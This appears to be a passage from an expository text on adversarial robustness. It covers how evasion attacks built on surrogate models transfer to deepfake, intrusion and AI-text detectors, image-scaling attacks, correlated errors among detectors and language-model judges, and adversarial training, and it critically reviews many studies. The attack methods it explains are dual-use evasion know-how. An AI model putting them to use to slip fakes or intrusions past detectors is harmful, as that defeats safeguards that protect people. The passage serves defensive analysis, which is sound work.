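Similar boundaries also can't easily explain why attacks built on an inaccurate surrogate sometimes work on an accurate target. Chen and Liu's *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) proposes an explanation based on the shape of natural data. Real pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, and many researchers think of that part as a thin, curved sheet. Chen and Liu assume that a classifier learns both roughly where the sheet lies and which regions of it belong to each class.

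In their model for two classes, the score is the product of two numbers. One is positive near the regions that the classifier assigns to one class and negative near those it assigns to the other. The other number is

(r − d)/(r + d),

where d is the input's distance from the sheet as the classifier has learned it, and r is a fixed distance. This number is 1 on the sheet, falls to 0 at distance r and is negative beyond that. If an attacker moves a picture more than r away from the sheet without changing the sign of the first number, the verdict flips.

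Two classifiers can therefore place the boundary between two classes differently but still make errors on the same altered pictures because they have learned a similar sheet. The theory also links the existence of transferable attacks to how sharply the sheet curves, which Chen and Liu offer as a reason why the attacks' success rates are hard to improve. These conclusions depend on classifiers having this two-part form. Chen and Liu show that neural networks can approximate this form, but that doesn't prove that ordinary training produces it.

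### Cases in which attacks fail to transfer

Two classifiers can both be accurate and easy to fool even when attacks on one don't work on the other. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this by changing the data for a linear and a quadratic classifier that told 3s from 7s. On the original digits, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

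Neither pixel identifies the digit by itself, so the linear classifier relied on the shape of the digit instead. The quadratic classifier could multiply the two pixel values, and their product identified the digit perfectly. Reversing the sign of the product was enough to fool the quadratic classifier but had no effect on the linear one. The usual attack on the linear classifier no longer fooled the quadratic one. An attacker could fool both only by combining the two changes.

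The example is artificial, but real networks can also rely on different patterns. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used a convolutional network, ResNet50, to build attacks meant to make other networks assign images to a particular wrong class. With a budget of 16/255 and their most effective loss function, the attacks succeeded on 40.0% of images against VGG16, another convolutional network, but only 3.9% against a vision transformer. When they instead built the attacks using a network trained to resist very small changes, the rates rose to 78.8% and 33.4%. They concluded that such a network relies on features that overlap with those of many ordinary networks. Training it to resist larger changes eventually made the attacks transfer less well, probably because it stopped using fragile features that the target networks still used.

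Attacks often transfer better between classifiers that share an architecture. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between closely related networks, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, and attributed it to their learning very similar features. But a shared architecture is not enough if training leads the networks to use different features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist attack. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, attacks built on the ordinary network fooled the resistant one 0.4% of the time, and attacks built on the resistant network fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time.

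Wang and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with different architectures. For each network, they marked whether each pixel value raised the penalty, lowered it or had almost no effect. The maps for different networks showed almost no similarity, and a simple attack on ResNet-50 fooled the other three networks only 1.4% to 3.6% of the time. The most successful method designed to find changes that transfer averaged 14.3%. With a budget of 16/255, that method averaged 71.9%, but Wang and colleagues warn that changes of this size can cause errors simply by damaging the image. A high success rate therefore doesn't always mean that two classifiers share a weakness. A low rate doesn't show that the target is secure either, because the attacker may have chosen an unsuitable surrogate, as Mamede and colleagues point out for deepfake detectors.

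## How often attacks carry over between detectors

The choice of surrogate matters so much that results from one pair of detectors are a poor guide to other pairs. Mamede and colleagues therefore trained 60 deepfake detectors that differed in known ways, and tested attacks built on each one against the other 59.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. A backbone is the network that turns a picture into features. Three were convolutional networks and three were vision transformers. Pretraining is training on another task before learning to spot fakes. Half of the detectors were pretrained to sort the everyday photographs in ImageNet, and the other half to recognise faces. The researchers then trained each detector either on one type of fake (swapped faces, faces given someone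 else's expressions, edited faces or wholly synthetic faces) or on all four.

Each of 60 detectors served in turn as the surrogate for altering 2,000 fakes with two attack methods, which produced 240,000 altered pictures. Pairing each surrogate with the other 59 detectors as targets gives 3,540 ordered pairs per method. Order matters because an attack may carry over from one detector to another but not the other way. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks. CW-EOT looks for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise, and it aims to push the score some way past the surrogate's threshold.

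The table shows the average share of fakes that got past a detector, counting only fakes that it had caught before the attack.

| How the attacker chooses the surrogate | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 99.8% | 99.96% | – |
| Average over all 59 other detectors | 7.2% | 19.5% | – |
| Best of the 59 for each picture | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
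| Best of the dissimilar ones for each picture | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |

For the last row, the researchers excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or whose training set contained all of the target's fakes. This left 30 surrogates for a target trained on one type of fake and 40 for a target trained on all four. Using two attack methods with each surrogate produced 60 or 80 altered copies of each picture, and the attack counted as a success if any copy passed.

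A cheating entrant who can submit only one picture has to choose a copy before seeing how the target responds, so the averages in the second row are a better guide to the chance of success. Trying many copies can give a high success rate even when transfer is very weak. If each copy had only a 2% chance of passing, independently of the others, at least one of 60 would pass 70% of the time.

The 64.5% figure is therefore an upper bound on an attacker's success with these surrogates and methods. An attacker who could submit every copy to the target and see the verdicts would reach it, but one with no access to the target would usually do much worse. A better method or a larger set of surrogates might succeed more often. The figure supports Mamede and colleagues' warning about unsuitable surrogates.

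This is weaker evidence about unrelated detectors, because even the "dissimilar" surrogates had a lot in common with their targets. A surrogate and its target could have the same pretraining, and all 60 detectors had learned from the same genuine pictures.

Many of the detectors were also poor at recognising unfamiliar fakes. Detectors trained on one type of fake had an average AUROC of 93.1% on that type, but the average for all 60 detectors on a mixture of types was 75.3%. The attacked pictures included all four types. A detector may only narrowly catch a fake of an unfamiliar type, which would make its verdict easy to flip. Attacks might therefore transfer less often between better detectors.

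### Shared backbones, pretraining and training data

Neekhara and colleagues had earlier found that attacks could transfer between deepfake detectors, but their four detectors differed in several ways at once. With 60 detectors, Mamede and colleagues could compare pairs that differed in only one respect. To measure the effect of a shared backbone, for example, they kept the pretraining and training data of both surrogate and target fixed and compared pairs with the same backbone to pairs with different ones. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the attack success rate.

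| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Type of fake used in training | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| General kind of backbone (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects were statistically significant, but their order of importance depended on the attack. A shared backbone mattered most for AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered most for CW-EOT. Leaving out any one backbone or training set did not change this pattern.

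Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone may react similarly to small changes, while detectors with the same training data may learn the same fragile cues. CW-EOT's changes have to still work after rotation and noise, so they may depend more on cues that different backbones can learn. The study didn't measure the detectors' gradients or features, so these explanations remain untested.

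Pretraining matters because developers often start from networks that anyone can download. With CW-EOT, attacks carried over 33% of the time between detectors pretrained on faces and 27% of the time between detectors pretrained on ImageNet. When the pretraining differed, the rates were 6% and 12%, depending on the direction. Learning to detect fakes apparently doesn't erase all the sensitivities a network acquired in pretraining. An attacker who guesses which public network a detector started from may therefore be more likely to succeed, even without knowing anything about its later training.

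Shared training data doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer between detectors. The all-types detectors were trained on all four types of fake, including every edited face used to train the face-editing detectors. Yet CW-EOT attacks between these two groups succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time, compared with 24% to 34% between the all-types detectors and those trained on any other single type.

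No group of detectors consistently produced attacks that transferred better. Attacks developed on transformers did not reliably transfer better to convolutional networks than attacks developed on convolutional networks did to transformers. But the researchers trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much transfer varies between training runs.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested attacks on networks that compare two satellite images of the same place and label what has changed. The attacks succeeded 88.1% of the time against the network they were built on, but only 4.4% of the time on average against other networks. The highest transfer rates were often between networks with related encoders.

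### Classifiers with hand-made features

For some older image classifiers, engineers choose which features to measure instead of having the classifier learn them. One example is the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which divides a picture into small cells and records how strongly edges run in each direction. These measurements are coarse, so one might expect them to discard the tiny changes that fool a neural network.

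Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested this idea on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They built attacks against a neural network, VGG16, and tried them on classifiers that used hand-made features called HOG. Under a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255, the classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy, with the largest drop from 78.0% to 31.9%. The researchers concluded that hand-made features provide no inherent protection.

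The study measured the classifiers' original accuracy on the same images used to train them. The attacked images were altered versions of these training images, so the results mix the effect of the attack with the loss of whatever the classifiers had memorised. Separate cross-validation, which tests a classifier on images left out of its training, gave much lower accuracy for three of the four classical classifiers. The table shows the results for one HOG setting.

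| Classifier | Training images | Images left out of training | Altered training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 54.3% | 26.9% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 35.2% | 23.4% | 20.8% |
| Kernel support vector machine (curved boundary) | 74.3% | 33.4% | 31.0% |
| Linear support vector machine (weighted sum) | 42.0% | 41.3% | 27.4% |

The problem is clearest with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image using the three most similar training images. If the image is itself a training image, one of those three is the same image with its correct label. Almost any alteration removes that perfect match. Even so, this classifier was slightly more accurate on attacked images than on unfamiliar, unaltered ones. The kernel machine's accuracy fell by more than half, but only to about its usual level on unfamiliar images, so the drop may have little to do with the attack's direction.

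The linear machine provides better evidence of transfer because it was about equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar images. Its accuracy fell by about a third with changes of size 4/255, and to 17.7% with changes of size 8/255, where guessing would give 10%. However, its accuracy was below 50% even before the attack. Comparing these results with the effect of random changes of the same size would help show how much of the loss came from transfer.

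The changes may also have been larger than stated. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images at a stated change size of 8/255, but changes that small should leave the similarity above 0.99 for ordinary photographs.

A multi-step attack reduced VGG16's accuracy to about 1%, while the one-step attack reduced it to 18%, but the multi-step attack did less harm to the classical classifiers in all 32 comparisons. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, found the same reversal in a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. A basic multi-step attack built on the network ResNet-50 fooled it 99.6% of the time, but fooled seven other ordinary networks an average of 19.6% of the time. A one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, but averaged 28.5% on the others. Repeated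 steps can fit an attack too closely to its surrogate, so many later methods vary the picture or the surrogate during the attack to find a change that fools more classifiers.

### Intrusion detectors

Training data seems to matter even more for some intrusion detectors. Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) trained Random Forest and XGBoost detectors on each of two collections of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. Attacks built on one kind of detector fooled the other 89% to 100% of the time when both were trained on the same collection. The rate was 5% to 44% between detectors trained on different collections, even though the researchers used only ten features that had the same meaning in both.

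They attribute the lower rates to differences in the data, since records from the two collections mostly fell in different regions of the feature space. An alteration that makes a break-in resemble harmless traffic on one network may not do so on another. An attacker would then need data similar to the target's, and a company's internal traffic is harder to obtain than public photographs.

These ranges rest on few comparisons. The four detectors give only four ordered pairs of different detectors trained on the same collection and eight trained on different ones. Random Forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, so the high rates may partly reflect their similar design. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) describes transfer between neural networks and tree-based detectors as weak.

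In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested a wider range of detectors with attacks built on one neural network. Across eight attacks and 15 detectors, an average of 41% of the altered break-ins passed as normal traffic. This rate includes any break-ins that a detector would have missed even without the alteration, so it isn't directly comparable with Mamede and colleagues' results.

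### Preparation steps as a shared weakness

An attack can also affect unrelated classifiers through the software that prepares their inputs. The harbour picture has 6 million pixels, but the detector receives only 224 × 224, or 50,176 pixels. The simplest way to shrink a picture is to copy one original pixel for each pixel of the small version. With this method, less than 1% of the original pixels determine the detector's entire input.

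*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) explains that an attacker can alter a large image so that it turns into a different one when software shrinks it. People looking at the original would see a harbour, for example, while the detector would receive another picture. The detector's verdict could be right for the picture it received but wrong for the one the entrant submitted. The same technique can cause a miss or a false alarm, depending on what the smaller image shows.

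*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) points out that image-scaling attacks don't depend on the learning algorithm. Two detectors can have different backbones, different training data and orthogonal gradients, but if they shrink pictures in the same way, both will receive the same wrong picture. Detectors with identical weights might also respond differently if their software resizes pictures differently. We therefore can't infer from this kind of transfer whether the networks have learned similar features.

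A few resizing methods withstand these attacks, according to *Preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning*, a page from the German AI research institute BIFOLD. But *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most defences designed for the resizing step failed when an attacker also exploited weaknesses in the network itself. Resizing attacks also affect newer systems that interpret both pictures and text. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026), general-purpose image filtering barely changed the success rate of one such attack.

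Text classifiers also have preparation steps, such as converting text to lower case and splitting it into tokens (Quiring, 2023, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*). If two AI-text detectors both convert essays to lower case, neither can use capital letters as evidence, however different their networks are.

### Large budgets and single surrogates

Transfer rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark allows changes of up to 16/255. This is twice the limit in the deepfake study, and large enough that damage to the image could cause some of the errors.

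One way to check whether an attack merely damages the picture is to require a particular wrong answer, since damage alone is unlikely to make a classifier label a dog as a teapot. Wang, Zheng and colleagues did this with attacks built on ResNet-50. When pixel changes were limited to 16/255, the best method's success rate fell from 71.9% to 11.7% when it had to cause the chosen error. At a limit of 4/255, it caused the chosen error 0.3% of the time. These low rates don't rule out shared weaknesses, because two networks can both misclassify the same altered picture but give different wrong answers.

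This check doesn't work for a detector with two verdicts, because each input has only one possible wrong answer. Comparing the attack with random changes of the same size would be more useful. If the random changes caused nearly as many misses as the attack, the attack's misses would be weak evidence of transfer.

Tests with only one surrogate can be just as misleading. At 16/255, a plain multi-step attack built on ResNet-50 fooled three other networks 6.2% of the time on average. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues built the attack on a transformer trained to resist attack, it fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average.

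The same attack method can produce very different results in different studies. A method called OPS fooled a vision transformer 90.6% of the time in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark but 65.0% of the time in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' test, although both used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The studies counted successes differently and may have used different versions of the networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that newer versions of ResNet networks are harder to attack than older ones with the same names.

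### Errors that were there before the attack

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used only images that every network in the comparison had classified correctly before the attack. The benchmark counts every wrong answer on an altered image as a successful attack, even if the network also misclassified the original.

This probably explains why success rates varied so little on a network trained to resist attack. The benchmark's gradient-based methods had success rates of 39.7% to 49.7% on that network, compared with 36.5% to 95.3% on VGG-16, an ordinary network. Since weak and strong attacks appeared to do almost equally well on the resistant network, it probably misclassified many of the images even without an attack.

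Suppose the resistant network misclassified 38% of the unaltered images and remained wrong on all of them after the attack. An attack with a reported success rate of 39.7% would then have flipped only 1.7 of every 62 correct answers, or 2.7%. An attack with a reported rate of 49.7% would have flipped 19%. The second attack would have changed about seven times as many correct answers as the first, although its reported rate is only 10 percentage points higher.

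*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) may have a more serious problem with counting ordinary errors as successful attacks. It tested seven networks on medical images. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet but not trained on the medical tasks, and a classifier that guesses at random among nine kinds of tissue is wrong 89% of the time without any attack. The study measured attack success over each entire test set, apparently including images that the networks had already misclassified.

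When the maximum allowed change to an image rose from 2/255 to 32/255, the reported transfer rate between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. From one transformer to another, it stayed between 91.4% and 92.8%. Curl and colleagues interpret this as evidence that an attack's success depends little on the size of the change. A simpler explanation is that the networks already misclassified most of the unaltered images, so larger changes had few correct answers left to flip. Reporting each network's accuracy on those images would help settle the question.

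### Averages and saved files

The benchmark's overall averages also include attacks on ResNet-50, the surrogate itself, which don't measure transfer. Excluding that result lowers the published average for the basic multi-step attack from 27.7% to 21.7%. Even the lower figure combines very different targets, since the attack fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time.

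Weak comparisons can make new attack methods look better than they are. When Wang, Ge and colleagues tested attack methods under the same conditions, several newer ones did worse than an older method called VMI-FGSM. They say the newer methods had looked better because earlier studies left out strong competitors or compared methods of different kinds.

Some tests also use altered pictures that ordinary image files can't store exactly. An attack may change a brightness value from 120 to 120.3, but a standard 8-bit file stores only whole numbers, so saving the picture rounds the value back to 120. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving altered pictures in a standard format before testing them, because an attacker would usually have to do the same.

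## Why several detectors often make the same mistake

Running several detectors and comparing their verdicts can catch errors, whether or not an attacker caused them. The competition's organisers could add a second detector and trust a verdict only when both agree. How much this helps depends on how often both are wrong about the same pictures. Studies of ordinary, untampered inputs have mostly found that classifiers share errors far more often than they would by chance.

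### The joint error rate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates of two detectors, and let r be the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, the errors are independent. If r is positive, they tend to fall on the same inputs. The share of inputs on which both detectors are wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the joint error rate for independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of language models. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors coincide on 0.5% of inputs. A correlation of 0.3 adds 2.0 percentage points, which makes the joint error rate 2.5%, five times the rate for independent errors. The joint rate can't exceed 5%, because every joint error is also an error by the better detector. It reaches that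 limit when r is about 0.69.

When two detectors make the same error, comparing their outputs doesn't reveal it. If their errors are independent, the weaker detector disagrees with 90% of the better one's mistakes, so a person who checks every disagreement will find that 90%. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.3, the person will find only about half of the better detector's mistakes. At the highest possible correlation, the weaker detector makes every mistake the better one makes, and the person will find none of them.

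False alarms and misses each have their own rate and their own correlation between detectors. Suppose the competition's second detector has the same rates as the first, 5% for false alarms and 20% for misses. The organisers can choose to flag a picture only when both detectors flag it, or whenever at least one does.

| Rule | False alarms, r = 0 | False alarms, r = 0.3 | Misses, r = 0 | Misses, r = 0.3 |
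|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Flag if both do | 0.3% | 1.7% | 36% | 31% |
| Flag if either does | 9.8% | 8.3% | 4% | 9% |

Each rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other, much as moving a threshold does. Both effects are smaller when the two detectors' verdicts are correlated, and if the verdicts were always the same, either rule would give the same result as one detector alone.

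### Shared errors among language models

Several large studies of shared errors use language models as classifiers by having them choose from a fixed list of answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

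Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. Different companies may also supply the same model. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

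These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they can't be used directly as a joint error rate for detectors. Two detectors that are both wrong about a picture necessarily give the same verdict. The 33% baseline also assumes that each wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong answer is much more plausible than the rest, even models with nothing in common will often choose it.

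Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models from five families judge whether claims were true or false, and measured the joint error rate, which is how often two models accepted the same false claim. They used small trained classifiers called probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the joint error rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

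Part of the reason is that correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors. Also, two of the five families each had only one model, which was relatively inaccurate and could appear only in mixed pairs. When the researchers left those two families out, there was still a drop from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first kind of probe, but no change with the second. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family was a poor guide to choosing a pair.

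Accuracy mattered more than variety. The probes made fewer joint errors than the models' own yes-or-no answers, 9.1% against 13.3% when both methods accepted equally many claims. Nearly all of this improvement came from lower individual error rates, since the correlation was no lower. The formula shows why accuracy can outweigh variety. If a detector with a 10% error rate is paired with one that has a 5% error rate, and their correlation is 0.3, the joint error rate is 2.5%. Pairing it instead with a detector that has a 15% error rate gives a slightly higher joint error rate, 2.6%, even if the correlation is only 0.1.

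### Why a vote can lose to its best member

With more than two classifiers, the usual rule is to take the most common answer. If each of 15 classifiers were right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models averaged about 75%. Their vote was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

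The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would help someone who didn't know which model was best. It lost to the best model partly because two models that scored below 60% had votes that counted as much as the best model's. Manrique and colleagues also note that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and conclude that the group collectively "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because each question had four options, and if fifteen models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

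A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k classifiers whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of effective votes is

k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence implied another. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

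All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The vote scored 72.0%, and the best model scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the vote scored 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points lower than the best model. The methods Kohli tried for giving more weight to accurate models recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the models' errors were correlated, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

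A panel with few effective votes can still be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Together they were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt. Whether a panel beats its best member also depends on how much better that member is than the others, so the number of effective votes isn't enough to predict it.

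### Why classifiers fail on the same inputs

Classifiers trained on similar data can learn the same misleading cues. If two companies both collect genuine photographs from the camera club's website, both of their detectors may learn to trust borders. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) gives evidence that image classifiers share such cues. It tested objects on different backgrounds and identified a combination that was hard to classify. That combination lowered the measured accuracy of all 18 classifiers in a separate evaluation group, although for three of them the drop could be due to chance. The classifiers that were weakest on ordinary ImageNet photographs lost the most accuracy.

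Training data leads detectors to make the same mistakes only if it contains the same misleading cues for each of them. Gorbett and colleagues had trained both probes in each pair on the same examples, so they checked whether this explained the correlation. Training each probe on a separate half of the data lowered the correlation by only 0.04 for one kind of probe and didn't lower it for the other. Two halves of one collection contain the same misleading cues, so a detector trained on new examples from the same source will probably repeat many of an earlier detector's errors.

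Shared components are another likely cause. Two detectors may start from the same public network, or lose the same details by shrinking pictures in the same way. Kim and colleagues' results for models with the same architecture fit this explanation, but such models often have similar training data too.

Some inputs are hard for any classifier. Kohli tried to measure this by sorting questions by how much the 100 people disagreed about them. If errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% to 14% of that shortfall. But questions that people find easy may still be hard for language models, so difficulty could matter more than this suggests.

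Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly. Two required a government document that the models had not received, and one concerned a court ruling from after their training. Another had the inconsistent answer option "thirty percent (10%)". These failures are weak evidence of how similar the models are, because no model could have answered reliably.

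Wrong test labels can make independent detectors appear to share errors. Suppose two detectors each misclassify 5% of pictures, independently of each other, and 2% of the test labels are wrong. On most of the mislabelled pictures, both detectors are right but are marked wrong. Each detector's measured error rate rises to 6.8%, and the measured correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.25. This could also help explain why accurate models seem to share more errors, since wrong labels may cause a larger part of their few remaining measured errors.

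Wrong labels probably don't explain all of the correlation that Gorbett and colleagues found. Their probes' errors had a correlation of 0.36 on a collection of simple factual statements with hardly any wrong labels, and 0.19 on the collection with the most wrong labels.

These studies can't show how much each cause contributes, because commercial models differ in data, architecture and later training at once, and their makers seldom publish the details. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. He suggests overlapping training data, similar tuning to human preferences and similar architectures as possible causes, but could not separate them. His figure is not comparable with the others here because he defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. Under that definition,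 two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1.

### Shared errors and shared weakness to attack

Two detectors can make the same ordinary errors without being vulnerable to the same attack. Suppose one detector relies on a picture's texture and another on its noise. If a new generator reproduces both realistically, neither detector catches its pictures. But if an attacker takes a picture from an older generator and corrects only its texture, the noise detector still catches it.

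*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) analyses pictures that a mathematical function generates from random numbers. Under its assumptions, two classifiers that make almost no errors on unaltered pictures still share adversarial examples. Classifiers can therefore have a common weakness that no test on unaltered pictures would reveal.

Most studies of attacks can't show how ordinary misses are related to misses caused by an attack. Mamede and colleagues, for example, counted an attack only if the target detector had caught the fake before it was altered, so their transfer rates exclude every ordinary miss.

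Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, came closer to measuring both. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy and measured how often attacks transferred between each pair. They also averaged each pair's raw scores on ordinary photographs and recorded how much this reduced the error rate. Across the 2,346 pairs, the correlation between attack transfer and the benefit of combining was −0.32. Pairs that shared more adversarial examples tended to gain less from being combined, as one would expect if they also shared more ordinary errors. But attack transfer accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the benefit.

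Using attack transfer to choose which classifiers to combine improved ordinary accuracy barely more than choosing them at random. Hwang and colleagues sorted the 69 classifiers into ten groups, so that those in each group had similar vulnerabilities. Combining five classifiers from a single group cut the error rate by 12.6% relative to their average. The reduction was 14.1% for five from different groups and 14.0% for five chosen at random.

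Architecture made the most difference to how well attacks transferred, and random starting weights made the least. The typical transfer rate was about 69% between copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in random starting weights, 26% between copies trained by substantially different methods, and 15% across the 69 architectures.

Other work also suggests that similar models tend to share adversarial examples, but doesn't link this to ordinary errors. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) searched among models of nearly equal accuracy for the one that best withstood an attack built on another model. As the attack grew stronger, the most resistant model was less like the one the attack was built on.

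For a direct answer, researchers would have to calculate the error correlation for many pairs of detectors on correctly labelled, unaltered inputs, and compare it with the attack transfer rate for the same pairs. They would need to analyse misses and false alarms separately, because the two can behave very differently.

### When a second detector helps

AI-text detectors are the clearest example of that difference. Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran two detectors on English web pages to estimate how many contained AI text (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026). One was an openly available version of Pangram, which was trained on labelled human and AI writing. The other was Binoculars, which has no such training and uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable a text is.

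The researchers ran Binoculars and the open Pangram on 1.77 million pages from before 2022. AI text was rare then, so they treated every flag as a false alarm. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, so the correlation was practically zero. Counting only the pages flagged by both would have reduced false alarms to 0.3% of pages. The open Pangram's false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. The same templates apparently did not trigger Binoculars.

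The two detectors tended to miss the same texts. On RAID, a collection of texts from many language models, each missed about 28% of the AI texts, and the correlation between their misses was 0.27. By the joint-error formula, both would miss about 13% of the AI texts, compared with 8% if their misses were independent. Text length doesn't explain the overlap, since the correlation was almost the same among texts of similar length. Some language models may write text that is hard for both detectors to recognise.

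Visokay and colleagues also tested Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same developer as the open version. Its misses correlated with the open version's at 0.43 on RAID and at 0.56 on texts that people and AI had written together. Based on the published figures, Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the RAID texts, and adding the open version would have reduced this only to 10%. Pangram 4 alone missed about as few texts as the two open detectors used together, so replacing a detector with a better one can help as much as adding a second. Pangram 4 also flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

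A second detector that uses a different signal helps only if it is also accurate. Some of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested flagged nearly every human-written paper, so they would be useless for checking another detector's result.

A second detector is therefore most useful if it is about as accurate as the first and uses a different signal. For the photography competition, one detector could examine the finished picture while the other checks the camera's raw data. Training the detectors on photographs from different sources should also make them less likely to learn the same shortcut, though there is less direct evidence for this than for using a different signal. A detector from another company may still use the same signal as the first, or have been trained on similar photographs.

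Before relying on a pair of detectors, the organisers can run both on pictures of known origin and count the pictures that both get wrong. With error rates of 10% and 5%, 1,000 genuine photographs would produce about five joint false alarms if the errors were independent and about 25 if r were 0.3. They would need a separate count for AI-generated pictures, since Visokay and colleagues' detectors had independent false alarms but overlapping misses.

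## Training and filtering defences, and the weaknesses they share

Developers can make a single detector harder to fool by training it on attacked pictures, or by processing each picture before classification so that small changes lose their effect. Adding a second detector doesn't make the first one harder to fool.

### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training searches for the worst change an attacker could make to each training picture, then adjusts the weights so that the network withstands it. As a formula, the aim is to find the weights θ that achieve

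min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where x is a training picture, y its label, f_θ the network, L the penalty, and δ any change within the budget. The inner problem belongs to the attacker, who wants the largest penalty. The outer problem belongs to the developer, who wants the average of those worst penalties to be as small as possible.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training software approximates a solution. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) started from a random change within a budget of 8/255 and took ten steps. Each step moved every value by 2/255 in the direction that raised the penalty, then pulled any value that had left the budget back within it. The software has to search again after each weight update, because changing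 the weights changes the network's weak points.

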